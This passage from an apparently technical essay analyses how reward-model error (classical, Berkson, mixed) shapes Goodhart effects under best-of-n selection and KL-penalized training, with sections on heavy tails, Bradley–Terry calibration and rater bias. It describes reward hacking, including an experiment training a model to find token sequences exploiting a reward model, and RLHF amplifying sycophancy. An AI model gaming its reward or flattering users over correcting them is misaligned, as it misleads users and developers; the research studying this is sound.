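Suppose instead that the score has Berkson error and is standard normal. The true values of the top 100 then average about 2.7, and those of the top ten about 3.4, whatever the distribution of B. This comparison slightly favours the Berkson score, because adding B spreads out the true values more than in the first case. The faulty classical score has a correlation of 0.95 with true value. A normal Berkson score with the same correlation, and with standard normal true values, gives a top-ten average of about 3.2.

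Best-of-n has the same problem. If one output in a thousand has the 10-point error, the winner's true value averages about 2.3 for n = 100 but only 1.4 for n = 1,000, because the larger sample usually contains a faulty output, which then wins. Some gain remains because the errors are all the same size, so when several outputs are faulty, the best of them wins. If the errors varied widely in size, that gain would disappear too.

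An error that never exceeds 10 is not technically heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that the same is true of every reward model's error, because a model with a limited context window has only finitely many possible inputs. They treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

### What remains without independence

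Theorems 5 and 6 both assume that the error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. They looked for a weaker condition that would preserve the favorable conclusion of Theorem 6. A counterexample in one of their footnotes shows that it is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every true value.

In the counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A high score can come from a high V with no error, or from a V between −1 and 1 with a large error. The second becomes overwhelmingly more likely as the threshold rises, because the error has twice the standard deviation of V. The average true value of the selected outputs therefore stays below 1. At a threshold of 10 it is about 0.6, compared with 2.1 if every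 output had an independent error of variance 4. The score with less error gives the worse result because its errors affect only mediocre outputs.

The correct limit is 1, not 0 as the footnote states. Within the interval, outputs with a higher V need less error to pass the threshold, and at very high thresholds this advantage concentrates the selected outputs near V = 1. The gain is therefore bounded but doesn't vanish. It would vanish if the noisy outputs were instead those with V between −1 and 0. If their V were between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, and hard selection would do worse than no selection.

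Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the same pattern for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose that right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first improves with n and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

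n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the larger standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. A modest difference in noise determines whether a developer ever encounters the problem. All the scores here have light tails, so measuring the tail would not reveal the problem in advance. Yano and colleagues report that real reward model scores were consistent with the theory.

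The result can be worse still when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal can then fall to minus infinity as selection gets harder, even if the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. In their example, the goal is never positive and has an exponential tail towards bad outcomes, while the error follows a power law whose tail is thicker for worse outcomes. Harder selection favours larger errors, which come increasingly from worse outcomes.

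*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which lighter-tailed error is more harmful, contrary to the usual advice about tails. The goal is exponentially distributed, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. With a power-law error whose density falls as x^(−b), the average goal among selected outputs shrinks in proportion to m^(−(b−1)), where m is the selection threshold. If b is 3, doubling a high threshold divides the average goal by four. A larger b makes the error's tail lighter and the decline faster, because the example ties large errors so closely to bad outputs.

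The Berkson result needs much weaker assumptions, because it holds whenever the score is calibrated. The scatter of true values can change with the score, have heavy tails or be skewed. In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at each true value, so the score is unbiased in Neyman's frequentist sense. A calibrated score is unbiased in his Bayesian sense, which is the only one of the two that applies after selection by score.

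Small departures from calibration also do limited damage. If the score overstates average true value by at most δ at every level, the selected outputs have an average true value of at least t − δ. This limit must hold even at the highest scores, where a developer has the fewest outputs to check. A classical score has no comparable guarantee when its error departs slightly from independence, because a dependence that affects only a few outputs can determine how much of the highest scores is true value and how much is error.

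### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues separately treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which doesn't apply a fixed threshold. They prove in Theorem 1 that if a score is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

The construction moves a little probability to very high scores. Suppose again that P(U > x) = 1/x³ for large x. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion and average 15,000. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the overall average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 instead also adds about 15, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If scores were standard normal, raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to one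 in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 50,000.

Theorem 3 extends this to language models. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. The developer's penalty on token probabilities therefore can't prevent the shift any better than a penalty on whole answers. Theorem 2 shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only slightly when the divergence is small. Together, the theorems imply that catastrophic Goodhart is possible when the score is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed. The average score can then rise without limit while the divergence goes to zero and the average true value stays where it was.

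These results concern which distributions exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, which could still raise true value. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Once the model has found outputs with extreme errors, worsening those errors raises the score more efficiently than improving ordinary answers does.

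Theorems 1 to 3 don't assume independence, so they apply to a Berkson score too. The score can still rise without limit at almost no KL cost. But a calibrated score can't be heavy-tailed unless true value is. For any s > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E[e^(sU)] = E[e^(s·E[V | U])] ≤ E[e^(sV)].

If V has a light upper tail, the right-hand side is finite for some s, so U has a light upper tail too. A heavy-tailed score therefore cannot occur with a light-tailed true value, which is the combination that produces catastrophic Goodhart.

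If V is heavy-tailed, the construction in Theorem 1 raises average true value as much as the average score, because it changes an output's probability only according to its score. In the numerical example, the model would behave as before 999 times in a thousand and produce something of enormous value once. An agent that trades shares might have a reward like this, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. The result depends on the construction using only the score. Another distribution could have the same high scores and the same small divergence but favour the worst outputs at each score, and neither calibration nor the KL penalty would rule it out.

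Under classical error with a KL penalty, average true value grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero, provided V is unbounded and V and X are independent and light-tailed (Theorem 4). At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of an output by a factor proportional to exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the average of exp(X/β) is the same at every true value, so the distribution of V changes exactly as it would if the score had no error. This argument needs exp(U/β) to have a finite average for every β, which normal tails ensure. Exponential tails also count as light under the paper's definition, but with them no optimum exists once β is small enough.

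If X and V are not independent, the average of exp(X/β) depends on V. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) identifies this average as an extra factor that distorts training, and gives an example where RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training. If the error at a given V is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the factor is exp(σ²/(2β²)). With a variance of 4, as in the example, training favours noisy outputs over exact ones by an extra factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 1/2.

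A developer can avoid the problem in Theorem 1 by capping the reward or transforming it so that it has light tails. Kwa and colleagues note that in the share-trading case, a capped reward gives the agent no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. A transformation that preserves the order of the scores also doesn't help with best-of-n, because Theorem 5 depends on which outputs have the highest scores, while the KL results depend on how far apart the scores are.

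Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran this transformation in reverse. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, after raising the size of each score to a power between 1 and 10. Powers above 1 gave the scores heavier tails without changing their order. A larger reward model provided the gold score. With the ordinary KL penalty and powers of 6 or more, the gold score rose, then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score generally kept rising. The transformation also enlarges the highest rewards relative to a fixed penalty, so tail shape may not be the only cause.

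The collapse disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of particular outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average score, even for many heavy-tailed scores. They derive a similar limit for best-of-n and conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. That conclusion applies only to runaway scores. By Theorem 5, the selected output's true value can still return to the average without selection while its score grows slowly.

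### How heavy the tails of real scores are

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution.

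Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it in one answer out of a hundred would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, roughly the same as best-of-n with 1.7 million samples. The search therefore found nothing close to the extreme scores at low KL divergence that Theorem 1 requires, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

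Theorem 5 is about the error, but the measurements are of the score. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They mention one exception, which they consider unusual, where the error and the true value are both heavy-tailed but their sum is not. A light-tailed Berkson score with a heavy-tailed blind spot B is an example, because the true value V = U + B inherits the heavy tail of B while the score U stays light-tailed. Inferring the error's tail from the score's is therefore safer under classical error, which is also the model in which heavy-tailed error is harmful.

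Later work on ordinary outputs also suggests that reward model scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tails of scores for various prompts and models were close to those of a normal distribution, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed. Zhang and colleagues describe commonly used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

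The result was different in their attack experiment, where they trained a language model to find token sequences that exploit Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer open reward model, without requiring the text to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal, and a separate reward model's ratings of the same outputs rose and then fell. So a light tail on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee a light tail on the outputs that training finds.

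Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied toxicity scores using a shape parameter that is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for bounded ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had not detected a problem in the pilot.

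Zhou's second false alarm came from the scale of the scores. The toxicity classifier gives probabilities between 0 and 1, which can't have a heavy tail, yet the tail estimates for four language models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) handles scores between 0 and 1 by measuring, for each prompt, how quickly they thin out near 1. This measure describes how the best-scoring answers to a prompt compare with each other, but doesn't describe the tail in Theorem 5.

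Even a reliable estimate of the score's tail would not show whether the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains why gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Detecting it requires outputs that have both a score and a trusted measurement of true value, including outputs near the top of the score's range.

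## Which error structure each way of training should produce

How a developer obtains a score suggests which kind of error to expect. Noisy ratings should lead to Berkson error if a reward model learns to predict them, but to something close to classical error if the developer uses them directly as rewards.

### Regression on ratings

Suppose that people rate outputs on a numerical scale, and the developer trains a reward model to predict the ratings with the smallest average squared error. Assume for now that the ratings equal the true values. Let Z be the information that the model can extract from the prompt and the answer, and let m(Z) = E[V | Z] be the average true value of outputs that this information can't tell apart. Any score f(Z) has an average squared error of

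E[(V − f(Z))²] = E[(V − m(Z))²] + E[(m(Z) − f(Z))²].

The cross term is zero because V − m(Z) averages zero at every value of Z. Training can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero only if the score equals m(Z). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the trained score is therefore U = E[V | Z], which is calibrated. If the network can correct its own score as a last step, training removes any predictable overstatement, just as Hyslop and Imbens's survey respondents remove it from their answers.

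A developer who trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model can't count on this. Suppose the layer has a single feature, z, which measures how detailed an answer is and has a standard normal distribution. Detail helps up to a point, and true value is z − 0.3(z² − 1). The best straight-line prediction of true value is U = z, because z and z² are uncorrelated. A regression of true value on this score has a slope of exactly 1, yet outputs that score 2 have a true value of 1.1, and outputs that score 3 have a true value of only 0.6. The overestimate grows as scores rise above 1, and selection picks the highest-scoring outputs.

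If each rating is the true value plus noise that averages zero for every output, then the average rating given Z is still E[V | Z], and the ideal score is the same as it would be with exact ratings. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* relies on this fact in a study of potassium intake and high blood pressure. The researchers couldn't observe true intake, so they fitted their prediction of it to the potassium in urine collected over 24 hours, a noisy measurement that nutritionists consider unbiased.

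Ruben Arslan's *Berkson Error* simulates regression on predicted values. Each data set contained 3,000 cases whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1, and an outcome that rose by 0.8 for each point of true score. The prediction was half of a measurement whose noise also had a standard deviation of 1, which is the conditional mean of the true score given that measurement. Regressing the outcome on this prediction gave an average slope of 0.802 over 1,000 data sets, and 96.1 percent of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope. In Arslan's classical simulation, raw measurements with less noise, a standard deviation of 0.7, gave an average slope of 0.538. The predictions contained less information than these measurements but gave the right slope because of their scale. When Arslan multiplied the raw measurements by their reliability, their average slope became 0.800.

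This result doesn't automatically extend to a sum of predictions, such as separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Arslan also simulated two true scores with a correlation of 0.5 and true slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated slopes averaged 0.668 and 0.533 when he predicted each true score from its own noisy measurement, and 0.601 and 0.400 when each prediction used both measurements. Each measurement carries information about both true scores, but separate predictions use it for only one. If a developer in this setting added 0.6 times the first separate prediction to 0.4 times the second, the combined true value would rise by about 1.19 for each point of the total. High totals would therefore understate true value, even though each prediction was calibrated.

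A score predicted from the full prompt and answer is also calibrated within each prompt, as best-of-n requires, because Z includes the prompt and so E[V | prompt, U] = U. This holds only if the model is flexible enough to learn different corrections for different prompts.

The error can still depend on the score. On a five-point scale, outputs with a score of 3 might all be worth exactly 3, while 97.5 percent of those with a score of 4.9 are worth 5 and the rest are worth 1. Both scores are calibrated, but only the outputs scored 4.9 include very bad ones. Regression on ratings should therefore produce errors that average out to zero at each score, as Berkson error does, but the developer has to measure how widely they spread.

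### Limited training data

A reward model trained on a limited number of ratings only approximates E[V | Z]. If L is the exact conditional mean, X is the estimation error, and B is the part of true value that the model can't detect, then U = L + X and V = L + B, which is mixed error. X depends on which outputs the raters happened to judge and what ratings they gave.

Suppose L and B each have a variance of 0.5, X has a variance of 0.25, and all three are independent and normal with mean zero. The average true value of outputs with a score of u is then (0.5/0.75)u, or about 0.67u. The best of 100 outputs has an average score of 2.17 and an average true value of 1.45. Without the estimation error, both averages would be 1.77, so the estimation error raises the winner's average score by 0.4 and lowers its average true value by about 0.3.

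The scores in this example have a variance of 0.75, and the true values have a variance of 1. A developer who noticed that the scores were less spread out might conclude that the error was purely Berkson, and would then overestimate the winner's value by 50%.

Rater noise, which cancels out of the ideal score, returns through X. In ordinary linear regression with p normally distributed features and n ratings, the estimation error has an average variance of

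σ² · p/(n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the ratings around the ideal prediction. With 1,000 features and perfectly accurate ratings, σ² is the variance of B, and about 3,000 ratings bring the estimation error down to 0.25. If each rating also contains noise with a variance of 1, the developer needs about 7,000. The formula doesn't carry over to large neural networks, but noisier or scarcer ratings should make their scores less accurate too.

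Scoring the same output twice doesn't reveal this error, because the trained model gives the same score each time. The error would change only if the developer trained another model, for example on new ratings. Checking the model on its own training data doesn't reveal it either. Arslan points out that the residuals of a linear regression are uncorrelated with its predictions in the sample used to fit it, no matter how well it fits. On training outputs the error can therefore look like Berkson error even when much of the score is noise.

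High scores from a model trained on limited data need not overstate true value. Developers can penalize large weights or stop training early, and both pull scores towards the average. The right amount of this shrinkage offsets the effect of X, and too much makes high scores understate true value.

### Pairwise comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of ratings. The developer usually fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

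P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(r₁ − r₂) is the predicted share of raters who prefer answer 1. Equal scores imply an even split, a gap r₁ − r₂ of 1 implies that 73 percent prefer answer 1, and a gap of 4 implies 98 percent. With unlimited data, the predicted shares equal the actual shares if some set of scores can match them all at once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the fitted scores converge to the true reward, apart from an added constant.

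The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores, so the training loss stays the same. This doesn't affect best-of-n or the optimum of KL-penalized training, because both compare answers to the same prompt. But a rule that withholds every answer scoring below 3 could apply a different standard to each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step.

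The unit of the score also has no fixed relation to value. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the Bradley–Terry model as one in which a rater perceives each answer's score plus random noise of a fixed size and chooses the answer with the higher total. If raters became twice as inconsistent, they would split more evenly over the same answers, and every fitted gap would halve. For models in which the noise can vary between answers, Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the scores and all the noise by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't reveal the scale, however many the developer collects.

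Even if the developer has fixed the constant and the unit, the score can still misestimate average value whenever raters use information that the reward model lacks. Suppose a set of pairs is identical in every feature the model uses. In half of them the first answer is better by 4, and in the other half the two answers are equally good, so the average gap is 2. Raters prefer the first answer 98.2 percent of the time in one half and 50 percent of the time in the other, or 74.1 percent overall. The fitted gap is therefore ln(0.741/0.259) = 1.05, about half the true average, whereas squared-error regression on ratings would have given 2.

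The gap shrinks because σ flattens out. Raters who prefer an answer 88 percent of the time at a gap of 2 can't prefer it much more often at a gap of 4. Epidemiologists call this effect the noncollapsibility of the odds ratio. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment raises the log-odds of an outcome by exactly 1 in each of two equally large groups. Averaged over both groups, the treatment raises the probability from 40 to 60 percent, a difference in log-odds of only 0.79.

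If the hidden gaps are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the fitted gap is approximately μ/√(1 + πs²/8), or about μ/1.6 when s = 2. When s is similar for all pairs, the answers keep their ranking, but high scores understate how much better the best answers are, whereas classical error makes them overstate it.

When the hidden gaps differ in sign, the fitted reward can even rank two answers in the wrong order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 for the rest. The average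 change is +1.2, but only 41.5 percent of users would choose the answer that mentions the grant, so the fitted gap is −0.34.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Least-squares regression on ratings instead converges to the average value. *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on the geometry of causal inference, makes the same distinction for medical effects. Noncollapsibility alone moves an estimate towards zero but not past it, whereas effects that differ between groups can reverse its sign.

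*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on the HelpSteer2 data, where raters both rated and compared the same answers. The regression models did better on benchmarks by a large margin, although an earlier study had found that the two methods performed similarly in models with about 70 billion parameters. The comparison data left out pairs that raters couldn't tell apart, which may have handicapped the Bradley–Terry models. Benchmarks that count correct choices also can't confirm the predicted difference in calibration.

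### Overfitted and mislabelled comparisons

Overfitting makes Bradley–Terry gaps too large, whereas hidden information makes them too small. The loss on a training pair keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the chosen answer, so a model that can memorize its training pairs will keep widening the gap. Suppose that 70 percent of raters prefer the first answer, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85, and that three raters judge the pair. All three agree 37 percent of the time, and when they do, the gap that best fits their votes is infinite. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) attributes its method's advantage on small data sets to the standard model's "severe failure from overfitting".

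Developers also widen the gaps when they replace split votes with the majority's choice, which Fang and colleagues describe as the standard approach. If each of three raters has a 70 percent chance of preferring the first answer, the majority prefers it 78 percent of the time, so the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to 1.29. Training on the vote shares avoids this, but Fang and colleagues point out that the model can then represent disagreement only as a smaller gap. A 60–40 vote gives a gap of 0.41 whether everyone finds the answers nearly equal or two camps disagree strongly.

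Raters' careless choices narrow the fitted gaps between answers. If raters record the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, even an obviously better answer wins only 90 percent of comparisons, so no correctly fitted gap can exceed 2.2. A true gap of 4 becomes 2.05 and a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.40, so larger gaps shrink more.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference data sets ranges from very small to nearly 50 percent. Randomly reversing half the labels would leave no information, so the highest estimates may count genuine disagreement as noise. The paper also reports that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels, and that wrong labels are more common on ambiguous prompts. The distortion of the gaps therefore probably varies by prompt.

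Whether a model's gaps are too wide or too narrow depends on the data and the length of training. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four answers. They converted the four scores into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, then computed the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by predicted probability and averages the absolute difference between that probability and the actual success rate.

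Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety questions and for answers that strayed from the topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small mistake can ruin an answer. The calibration measure ignores the sign of each difference, so it doesn't show whether the gaps were too wide or too narrow.

Even a very low calibration error of this kind shows only that a model predicts choices well, not that it measures value well. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model to predict ordered grades, then fitted a scale and an offset that converted score gaps into probabilities. The calibration error on the held-out half of the benchmark data was 2.76 percent. A developer could rely on such a model for the probability that one answer beats another, but still wouldn't know how much better the winner is.

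### A single rating or verdict as the reward

A developer can also use ratings as rewards without training a model on them. A person might rate each candidate once, or a language model acting as a judge might sample one verdict for each. The noise then goes directly into the score, U = V + X. A rater's momentary lapse can therefore decide which output wins, whereas in a training set it would affect only one rating among thousands.

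A single vote shows the size of the effect. Let the true value V be the share of raters who would approve of an answer, and let U be the vote of one randomly chosen rater, 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. For any given V, the vote equals V on average, as in classical error. If V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average true value is 2/3 for answers with a vote of 1 and 1/3 for answers with a vote of 0. The reliability is 1/3 for one vote and k/(k + 2) for the average of k votes, so ten approvals out of ten imply an average true value of 0.92.

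The error isn't exactly classical, because it depends on the true value V. Its variance is V(1 − V), which is largest for answers that divide raters evenly. Most rating scales also create this dependence because they have a top and a bottom. An answer that deserves 5 out of 5 can only be rated correctly or too low.

Single ratings can be very noisy. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites a data set in which one round of ratings had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

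Whether disagreement among raters counts as error depends on the definition of true value. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects raters' beliefs and experience. If true value means average approval, both noise and disagreement make a single vote an unreliable measure of it. If true value means usefulness to a particular person, that person's dissenting vote may be the most accurate one.

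A language model used as a judge makes some errors that vary between random samples and others that don't. Averaging many verdicts on the same answer removes only the errors that vary. Setting the judge to always give its most likely verdict makes the score repeatable, but doesn't correct any errors in how it interprets the answer.

Instead of sampling verdicts, a developer can use the probability that the judge assigns to a verdict. These probabilities tend to be too extreme. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that every general-purpose model was substantially overconfident. Calibrating their probabilities required dividing the log-odds by a constant between 2.7 and 9.0, depending on the model. Dividing by 2.7 reduces a stated 99 percent to about 85 percent, and dividing by 9.0 reduces it to about 62 percent.

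*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) found that judges from the Qwen2.5 family ranked summaries better than other models did but were more overconfident. Overconfidence resembles classical error because high scores overstate true value in both cases, but overconfidence can occur without any noise.

### Biases that raters share

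The argument for regression assumed that rating errors average zero for every output. Suppose instead that raters add b(Z) to the rating of an output because of some feature they like, such as length or flattery. The ideal regression score is then E[V | Z] + b(Z), and

E[V | U = u] = u − E[b(Z) | U = u].

The score is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of ratings, but it overstates true value wherever the favoured feature is common. More data makes the model reproduce the bias more accurately.

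Flattery makes b depend on E[V | Z]. If the two were independent, b would act like X in the mixed model, and a constant discount could correct for it when the variables are normal. Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the reference answers agree with it. An answer that corrects the belief is worth 1 and an answer that agrees is worth 0, but raters add 1.5 for agreement, so the scores are 1 and 1.5. Best-of-n selects an agreeing answer unless all n answers correct the user. For n = 4, selection raises the average score from 1.25 to 1.47 and lowers the average true value from 0.5 to 0.06. The score in this example falls as true value rises, which neither classical nor Berkson error describes.

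Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how such a bias enters a reward model. They consider all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If a Bradley–Terry model can match the raters' preferences exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average score if and only if the average log-odds are positive. A few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can outweigh many mild preferences for it.

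They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selected agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The experiment shows that the bias is common in reward models, but it doesn't separate the bias that came from the raters from the bias that training added.

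*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people, using answers altered to contain more of a particular feature. The models favoured agreeable answers about as strongly as people did, which suggests that they had learned this preference from raters. The models' preference rates differed from people's by about 15 percent for structured formatting and by more than 50 percent for vague answers and jargon, so a reward model's scores can contain biases that the raters did not have.

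Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences the Gemma model expressed under written principles discouraging sycophancy, and the fitted reward for sycophancy was still positive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which developers rewarded answers for meeting written criteria, and 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that required an answer to include something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, so the score favoured length without any human preference for it.

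Neither agreement among raters nor a good fit to their comparisons rules out a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, which quality checks based on agreement will miss. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a consistent taste for familiar formats or concise answers. The scores then rank an answer with lower considered value above a better one whenever its advantage in appeal to that taste is larger than the difference in considered value.

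A developer can't solve the problem by removing every effect of length, because length sometimes makes an answer better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing the correlation between score and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had reason to want a longer answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also treats surface cues as features that predict the chosen answer in the training data. A conditional mean should use such cues as long as they predict value in the reference distribution, though they may not still predict it after optimization.

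The table gives the structure to expect on reference outputs, which a developer can then check against trusted measurements.

| Source of the score | Expected error | What breaks the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings, ample data | Berkson in the average, so high scores need no discount | A model too rigid to fit the data; rater bias |
| Regression on ratings, limited data | Mixed, so high scores need a partial discount | Regularization, which can cancel or reverse the overstatement |
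| Bradley–Terry, ample data | Calibrated for preferences; gaps in value tend to be too small | Majority labels, which widen gaps; hidden gaps of opposite sign, which can reverse rankings |
| Bradley–Terry, overfitted | Gaps too wide, so high scores need a discount | Careless labels, which narrow gaps |
| One rating or sampled verdict | Close to classical | The ends of the rating scale; judge errors that repeat on every sample |
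| Any of these with a shared rater bias | Neither model; a regression score can be calibrated to ratings and wrong about value | A bias independent of quality, which acts like added noise |

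## Testing which model fits a given reward model

To test for either kind of error, a developer needs both the reward model's score and a gold score for each output. A gold score is a more trusted measurement that stands in for true value, such as the average rating of several experts or the share of tests that a computer program passes. The reward model should not have been trained on these outputs, because errors on training data can look like Berkson error even when they are mostly noise. The outputs should also come from the model that the developer plans to optimize.

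Each prompt needs several answers, because selection compares answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Wen and colleagues, gives another reason. For a fixed number of test answers, tests with more answers per prompt generally predicted the results of optimization better than tests with more prompts.

### The two slopes

The test consists of two linear regressions on the same data. Regressing V on U gives the value-on-score slope, Cov(U, V)/Var(U), which is how much true value rises on average for each extra point of score. Regressing U on V gives the score-on-value slope, Cov(U, V)/Var(V). Suppose for now that the gold score equals the true value. Classical error makes the covariance equal to Var(V), Berkson error makes it equal to Var(U), and in the mixed model, where U = L + X and V = L + B, it equals Var(L). The slopes are therefore:

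| Error | Value-on-score slope | Score-on-value slope |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Var(V)/Var(U), below 1 | 1 |
| Berkson | 1 | Var(U)/Var(V), below 1 |
| Mixed | Var(L)/(Var(L) + Var(X)), below 1 | Var(L)/(Var(L) + Var(B)), below 1 |

The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between score and true value, so both can equal 1 only if the correlation is perfect. In the best-of-100 example, where the squared correlation was one half, classical error gives a value-on-score slope of 0.5 and a score-on-value slope of 1, and Berkson error gives the reverse.

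If both slopes are below 1, we can use the same data to estimate how much error of each kind the score contains. The covariance estimates Var(L), so subtracting it from Var(U) gives an estimate of the noise Var(X), and subtracting it from Var(V) gives an estimate of the blind spot Var(B). If either result is clearly negative, the mixed model is wrong. A value-on-score slope above 1 means that the score understates differences in value, as Bradley–Terry scores tend to do when raters have information that the reward model lacks. A score-on-value slope above 1 means that the score exaggerates differences, as an overconfident judge's scores do.

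The developer should also compare the averages, because a slope of 1 doesn't rule out a constant offset. *CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating learning environments, compared an automated reward with human ratings of 128 pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. An offset like this matters to a developer who publishes only pages that score above 0.5.

### Putting both scores on one scale

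Doubling every score halves the value-on-score slope and doubles the score-on-value slope. If the correlation is positive, a developer can get a slope of 1 in whichever regression they choose by changing the unit of the score. The test is informative only if the score and the gold score have the same unit for a reason independent of the test data.

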